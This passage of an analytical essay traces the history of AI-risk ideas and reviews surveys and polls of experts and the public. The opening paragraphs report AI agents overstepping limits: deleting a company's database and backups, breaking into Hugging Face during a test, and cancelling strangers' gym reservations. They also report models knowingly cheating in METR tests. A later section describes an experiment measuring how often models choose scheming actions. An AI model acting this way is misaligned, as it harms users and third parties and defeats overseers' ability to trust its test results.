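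Karnofsky predicted people's behavior poorly. He had told Tallinn that people don't let software act on its own until they are very confident that it is safe. The agent that deleted a company's database and backups, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test, suggest that people are less careful than that. But these cases support his claim that tools are safer than agents. If the agent that cancelled strangers' gym reservations had only suggested doing so, its user could have said no.

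He was also only partly right about hasty developers. AI companies have raced each other to release agents, yet they have worked on getting models to do what users intend, partly because such models sell better. Karnofsky had half expected this. He pointed out that programmers often judge software's intelligence by how helpful it is, so friendliness might come naturally with success. But friendliness doesn't come reliably, since some models knowingly cheated in METR's tests.

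### How the funder changed his mind

Karnofsky's 2012 post also criticised the institute as an organisation. He thought it had few impressive endorsements and had lost far too much to a 2009 theft of $118,803, in a year when its budget was $541,080. Luke Muehlhauser, its new director, agreed with many of the complaints. He wrote in the comments that when he phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

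Four years later, Karnofsky had come to support the cause. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had first guessed that AI experts had strong reasons not to worry, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. He changed his mind as he got to know researchers, saw how they received *Superintelligence*, and heard reports of a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, organised the conference, which brought AI researchers together with people who had long worried about superintelligence. Musk gave $10 million for safety research soon afterwards.

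By then Karnofsky was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that had grown out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. He announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the project would place a larger "bet" on AI risk that year than on any other cause, though not necessarily in money. In 2017 the project granted OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

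This is the best-documented part of the route, because Karnofsky, who controlled the money, wrote down what had persuaded him. He had asked for endorsements from respected people, and he got them partly through a book by Bostrom, a former Extropian, and a conference organised by a group that Tallinn, a Singularity Institute donor, had helped to found. The endorsements were therefore not fully independent of the community that had first made the arguments. But neither Bostrom nor Tallinn could make AI researchers agree with them.

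### What the laboratories' founders have said

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had read Yudkowsky's posts. Karnofsky's critique mentions Legg's comment on a 2008 post about friendly machines, in which Legg seemed to be imagining something like a tool. In 2011 he told a LessWrong interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, and their connection to the summit led them to Peter Thiel, who backed it and became an early investor in DeepMind.

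OpenAI's founders have been more explicit. Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, and in early 2015, months before the two started the company together, Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind get funding, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted the opposite, but he had first-hand knowledge of the decision to start OpenAI.

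Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was on the 2011 phone call between Karnofsky and Tallinn. He wasn't persuaded, because he thought "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were such vague ideas that they probably wouldn't apply to what actually happened. When Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that he met the institute again in 2013 as a scientific adviser to the funder. He knew the arguments well, but we can't tell from this which of his later views came from them.

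The link to how companies train their models is clearer. In 2013, Paul Christiano was developing mathematical work from one of the institute's workshops, according to Open Philanthropy's meeting notes, *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*. In 2017 he, Amodei, Legg and three colleagues published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", which described an early version of the preference training that developers later used for chatbots. Its introduction cites *Superintelligence* on the danger that a system's objectives won't match our values. The citation documents an influence on why the researchers thought the problem mattered, but their method draws more on earlier machine learning research.

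Shared vocabulary is much weaker evidence. Hassabis said in a talk reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people may look back and realise they were standing in "the foothills of the singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) treats such remarks as a sign that the industry's leaders now take the singularity seriously. But Hassabis could have picked up the word from Vinge, Kurzweil or a film. The Center for AI Safety lists Legg and OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever among the signatories of its statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which shows that they shared a concern but not where they got it.

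### The case against the lineage

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked these ideas before they had much money behind them. He called talk of superintelligence and immortality "superlative", and thought it turned practical questions about technology into something like religion. In a comment on Carrico's *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a reader signing as "Utilitarian" listed ten claims he attributed to Carrico. They included claims that enthusiasts ignored mainstream scepticism and politics, gave too little weight to immediate problems, and had built a cult with its own end of the world and superhuman beings.

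In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the wish to build general AI to a group of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, Extropianism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority). They argued that these ideologies inherited ideas and prejudices from twentieth-century eugenics. They also argued that nobody can properly test a general system for safety, because it has no defined purpose to test it against.

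In "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues described a community held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and whose members then took jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations. These activities reinforce one another. People join through a forum, funders pay them to do research, and their research gives forum members more to discuss.

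Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, added that warnings about extinction help big AI companies, which can argue that only they are responsible enough to build such dangerous machines. He complained that most scholars of existential risk are white men from rich countries. He also discussed a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996. Bostrom apologised for it and repudiated it in 2023, but Grba thought Bostrom had failed to withdraw its claim about race and intelligence.

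### Does the origin of an argument matter?

"Utilitarian" replied to Carrico that environmentalism and socialism could also be compared to religion, and that the substance still had to be examined. This reply is correct but limited. Whether a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, and whether Turner's theorem is true, don't depend on who noticed the problem first or who posted to the Extropians list.

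Another commenter, jimf, replied that nobody inside the movement was examining the substance impartially. He recalled that in 2004 somebody close to the Singularity Institute claimed on the SL4 list to have "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to write an AI. Nobody there, jimf said, seemed to find this outrageous. "Utilitarian" agreed that the danger had been close to zero. The story comes from a hostile reader's memory, but it illustrates a problem with relying on a group to check its own beliefs.

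The problem is worst when we judge an argument by how many people accept it. If each reader has an even chance of spotting a flaw, ten readers who judge independently will all miss it about once in a thousand times, but ten who learned to think about the subject from the same posts might all miss it half the time. So if Ahmed and her colleagues are right about how the field grew, agreement within it is weaker evidence than it looks. We would have to give more weight to people who came from outside, such as the philosophers who found that Turner's theorem proves less about catastrophe than some readers supposed.

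The reply doesn't help with questions of value either. Starglider's designers would have decided what counts as "severe harm", and a narrow group could build its prejudices into that definition without making a logical mistake. The reply also doesn't answer Gebru and Torres's point about testing, which is about engineering and would be just as strong if the field had no history. Karnofsky had made a related objection when he refused to trust an untested proof of Friendliness.

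Grba misstates Bostrom's argument when he writes that Bostrom expects intelligent machines to dominate because evolution shaped people and animals to use intelligence that way. Bostrom argues from instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on evolutionary history. Grba is more convincing when he points out that the arrival of superintelligence would be a unique event, so forecasters have no earlier cases to check their predictions against. His point about companies gives us a reason to discount their warnings as evidence, but a company can also profit from a true warning.

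### When models read the warnings

Companies train language models on text from the web, which includes decades of writing about machines that deceive people and seize power. If a model learns from that writing how an AI is supposed to behave, the warnings might help bring about what they describe. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models from scratch on different amounts of such writing.

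Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, including stories about characters such as HAL. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total and included mock research papers, news stories and film plots. One model's invented documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described AI systems behaving well in difficult situations.

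The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning at odds with what the model's developers wanted. For example, a model designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. About 2,700 of the situations came from articles and similar sources, and the invented documents covered the same situations. The other 1,500 came from textbooks, and none of the invented documents were based on them.

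| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and that effect carried over to questions the examples hadn't covered. The bad examples raised the rate of choosing the misaligned action by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the others. A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the models with rates of 45 and 51 per cent may have had no strong tendency either way.

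Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, the kind that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model given the good examples. Surprisingly, the model given extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. The harm from bad examples lasted in some other versions, where the researchers added them only near the end of the original training.

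These small models answered multiple-choice questions and weren't capable of complicated deception. The researchers could afford to train each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. They also didn't use the reinforcement learning that companies now use to train reasoning models and agents. The models trained on the good examples scored two to four percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability.

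The experiment also can't show how much harm the forums did. The filter removed news stories, technical papers and science fiction along with any posts about Friendly AI, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. The result isn't a good reason to stop writing about the danger. Many of the documents that helped most described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it, and writing them required describing the harmful action.

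## How worried are experts and the public?

In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and wanted to reassure the public. In a December 2024 survey, half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10 per cent or more. By September 2026 most Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Worry has grown, but these groups answered different questions, and changing the group or the wording can change the result tenfold.

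### The researchers who weren't worried

Eric Horvitz set up the panel in 2008, when he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson were not among them. After several months of calls and emails, the panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

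Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". Panel members were also sceptical about a coming singularity and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They blamed novels and films for much of the fear, and one subgroup suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes".

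Yet some panel members also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to separate its forms. Without a settled definition, it is hard to be confident that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. The panel's confidence probably came more from the state of the field, since Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly called their progress somewhat disappointing. Horvitz and Selman did not say how many members held each view.

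About five years later, Selman wrote in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had lost that confidence. He thought the main reason was that machine perception had finally begun to work.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a survey to 549 people, and 170 (31 per cent) replied. The results appear in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), which was first published about a decade earlier. The typical respondent gave even odds that machines would do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person by 2040 to 2050, and a 75 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years.

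On average, the 170 respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe, at 18 per cent. But 72 of them had attended conferences on general AI, a subject that most AI researchers then avoided. Only 29 came from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors, and they gave an average of 8 per cent.

The research group AI Impacts has since run four larger surveys, led by Katja Grace. It tries to contact everyone who recently published at leading AI conferences or, since 2023, in one leading journal. Respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the surveys call "high-level machine intelligence".

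| Survey | Response rate | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 17% | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The 2016 survey asked only about "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. The later surveys also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is the question in the last column. AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, summarises them.

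The median answer doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, but the average rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next. The response rate also fell by a third, so some of the change may come from different people answering.

Survey respondents don't answer consistently. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The median estimate was 5 per cent among those asked about any future AI advance, and 10 per cent among those asked only about human inability to control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

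The experts' forecast dates are also hard to reconcile. In the latest survey, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't give the same odds to every occupation being fully automatable until 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the experts' forecast should explain why they prefer it to 2098.

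### What they think of the loop itself

A researcher could fear extinction without believing in Good's loop, so survey questions about the loop are more relevant here. AI Impacts asked respondents to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* to assume that high-level machine intelligence already existed. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that worldwide technological progress would then become about ten times faster within two years, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty.

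Some respondents also read a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent thought there was "about an even chance" that the argument was broadly correct. This shows much less scepticism than in 2009, though most of these researchers seem to expect something closer to a soft takeoff.

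These questions still don't show whether respondents expect a runaway intelligence explosion. Someone who expected only a temporary growth spurt could answer "yes" to the question about speed and also believe that Good was wrong about an explosion.

Forecasters have estimated the chance of a smaller acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study on whether AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually good records of prediction. According to METR (2025), which ran the study with the Forecasting Research Institute, the groups had only eight and ten members, so one person changing their mind could noticeably move either median.

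*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the companies. Company researchers may know about unpublished results, but people who expect explosive growth also have more reason to join such a company, and the interviews don't show how much either explains the difference.

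In the newest poll on the subject, the website Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26 per cent thought recursive self-improvement already existed, 21 per cent expected it within two years, and 3 per cent said it would never happen. Even if the sample were random, the first figure could easily be off by eight or nine points. The wide spread of answers also suggests that people have different things in mind. Cybernews described a system that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue with little human involvement. A coding assistant might already qualify if "helps" and "little" are read loosely, so the AAAI panellists had good reason to want a better definition.

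Almost 64 per cent of the same researchers found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, which is compatible with finding such a risk plausible.

### Who answers

When the 2023 results came out, Scientific American ran an article called *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Worried people may be more likely to fill in a survey about the future of AI, and with a 10 per cent response rate, this could greatly affect the results. In December 2024, 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question put the chance at 10 per cent or more. That is about 760 people, or 4 per cent of the nearly 20,000 whom AI Impacts invited, and we don't know what those who didn't answer think.

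AI Impacts' *FAQ* offers several reasons to think the bias is small. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid to take part. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Most importantly, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median answer of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else.

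This is good evidence that committed worriers didn't produce the result, but weaker evidence about people who ignore all surveys or think guessing about the distant future is silly. AI Impacts also thinks the leading AI companies are under-represented, because they now publish less at the conferences where it finds people to survey. If Field and colleagues are right about how company and university researchers differ, including more company staff might raise the numbers.

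Groups that gather out of interest in the subject give much higher answers to similar questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes one such group, the audience at a Harvard event.

| Who answered | Why they were in the sample | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | They had published in a leading venue | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | They had published in a leading venue | 10% |
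| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | They were due to attend a meeting on existential risk | 25% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | They chose to come to an event on AI risk | About 50% |

The questions were not identical, so some of the differences in the table are too large or too small. For example, the 2026 leaders considered only the years before 2100, and the Harvard audience chose from ranges rather than writing in a number. But those details probably don't explain most of the tenfold gap. The leaders have probably thought about the subject far more than the average AI author, but they also took up this work because they thought the risk was high.

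### Extinction is not the main worry

Researchers worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI with badly set goals. In the December 2024 survey, 83 per cent said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77 per cent said the same about manipulation of public opinion. The figures were around 70 per cent for authoritarian control, growing inequality and dangerous groups getting powerful tools. For a powerful AI with badly set goals, the item closest to the genie argument, the figure was 46 per cent.

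The gap is wider when surveys ask open-ended questions. In a 2025 survey that let more than 4,000 AI researchers name their own main concern, only 3 per cent named existential risk. This is consistent with AI Impacts' findings, because someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may still spend more time worrying about fake videos. The 2025 survey's response rate was only 4 per cent.

Estimates of the risk also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business went on as usual. But a catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, and the financial threshold is far lower than a million deaths, let alone extinction. With practical safeguards,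 five risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

Worried researchers also disagree about what to do. When asked in December 2024 which pace of AI development would make them most hopeful, 34 per cent chose faster, 29 per cent the current pace, and 34 per cent slower.

### What forecasting panels add

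The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of experts so it can compare their short-term predictions with what happens. In its June 2026 update, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

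These dates are conditional on such an AI arriving before 2100, and leaving out that condition makes the panel sound more confident than it is. The panel's median estimate of the chance of arrival before 2100 was 80 per cent. A forecaster who gave those two answers would put the chance of general AI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, so she would reach 50 per cent only after 2050.

AI Impacts' respondents named an earlier year than the panel did, 2042, for machines that can also do every physical task. The panel may be more careful, or it may be too slow to update. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Company leaders have overestimated it. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as predicting AI "broadly better than almost all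 humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. A good record on questions about next year is some reason to trust a forecaster, but no one's forecasts for 2050 can be checked yet.

Survey questions can also be confusing. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the experts had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23 per cent to the question the institute asked and zero to the one it reported.

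### The warnings of 2026

Many people first heard about these worries in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon's concern and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, though he said the risk from present models was low. A summary above the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) replaced "within the next decade" with "this decade", cutting the period by more than half.

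*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some higher figures from other researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he thought there was a 50 per cent chance of such safeguards, and that they would remove the danger completely, his overall figure would be 35 per cent. Averaging these figures makes no sense because they estimate different things.

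Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, who had long defended the view that takeoff would be more gradual, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Irving's estimate came from interviews by Palisade Research, in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave a figure of at least 10 per cent and called it absurdly high. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and released 12. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that those who agreed mostly had something to say. The interviews can help explain why insiders are afraid, but they don't measure how many are.

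Signed letters have a similar limitation. More than 1,250 AI researchers and executives signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". ACS's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data* describes it as begging the American government to slow AI down. But the passages it quotes warn only that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately. Someone who didn't want a slowdown yet could still sign a letter that said this.

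We also don't know how many people declined to sign, and those who disagreed had no opposing letter to sign. A letter can still show that some serious researchers are worried. It is also useful when people from rival companies sign together, as staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did here. The same is true of a September paper whose authors included the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

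In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Irving thought this was too little, because a company that believed the danger was real could stop on its own. Amodei could answer that less careful companies would then take the lead, much as Vinge had expected. In her interview with Palisade, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her too, since an AI company pays her.

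Some prominent researchers remained unconvinced. That September Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, still thought that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine *Alliancy* reported. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed claims that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already general AI. Neither position rules out an intelligence explosion by another method, or harm from machines that fall short of general intelligence.

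Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about AI's future are mostly not technical. People disagree about whether something non-biological can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology keeps accelerating or levels off. Fisher and Severini note that Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and called himself "mildly depressed". They conclude that knowing how AI works isn't enough to make someone an expert on its future. I think this is right about dates and long-run growth, but less so about whether a particular system cheats or resists shutdown, because researchers can test that.

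### What the public thinks

Most Americans were already worried about AI before Coxon resigned. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 63 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53 per cent that it would destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026).

In the same poll, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Continuing to use chatbots is weak evidence that someone's fear of AI is insincere, because one person who gives them up loses a useful tool and barely changes the risk. SmarterArticles, however, finds it puzzling that people keep using something they think may kill them.

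The polling company Public First asked about extinction again for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after Amodei's essay. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the answers of 2,064 American adults. Seventeen per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, for a total of 63 per cent. That is ten points higher than in the YouGov poll, but it doesn't show a ten-point rise in concern, because "moderate risk" and "somewhat likely" mean different things. Many people would call a 5 per cent chance of extinction a moderate risk without calling it somewhat likely.

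Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, between 55 and 65 per cent of people in each of the six countries, including the United States, saw at least a moderate risk, while between 22 and 33 per cent thought the risk very low or non-existent. An average of 12 per cent thought destruction almost certain, and Americans were more pessimistic than most.

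People's numerical estimates are even more sensitive to wording. AI Impacts describes a 2023 experiment in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They put the chance of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that the effect has appeared only once, as far as it knows, and that people who mean almost zero would more naturally write 0 or 1 per cent than 5. That is a reasonable defence of surveys of AI researchers, who work with probabilities, but I would trust it less for surveys of the general public.

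Support for a pause also depends on how pollsters describe it. When Public First asked Americans to choose between pausing to reduce the risks and continuing in order to gain significant benefits, 48 per cent chose the pause, 31 per cent chose to continue and 22 per cent didn't know. A few days earlier, Data for Progress had asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set safety rules. Sixty-eight per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

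Excluding people who didn't choose a side narrows the gap from 20 points to 12, with 61 per cent wanting a pause in the first poll and 73 per cent in the second. The remaining gap could come from the wording, since Data for Progress described a temporary pause with a clear end and Public First reminded people what they would give up. The samples also differed, and likely voters aren't typical of all adults. In a third September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

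Jobs are a separate worry, on which the public and experts differ more clearly. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 64 per cent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 39 per cent of AI experts. Only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to be good for the country overall, compared with 56 per cent of the experts. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026) reports that people in the six-country poll were also more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs than to create them. Someone could want a pause because of jobs alone, without knowing about the risk of a machine taking its instructions too literally.
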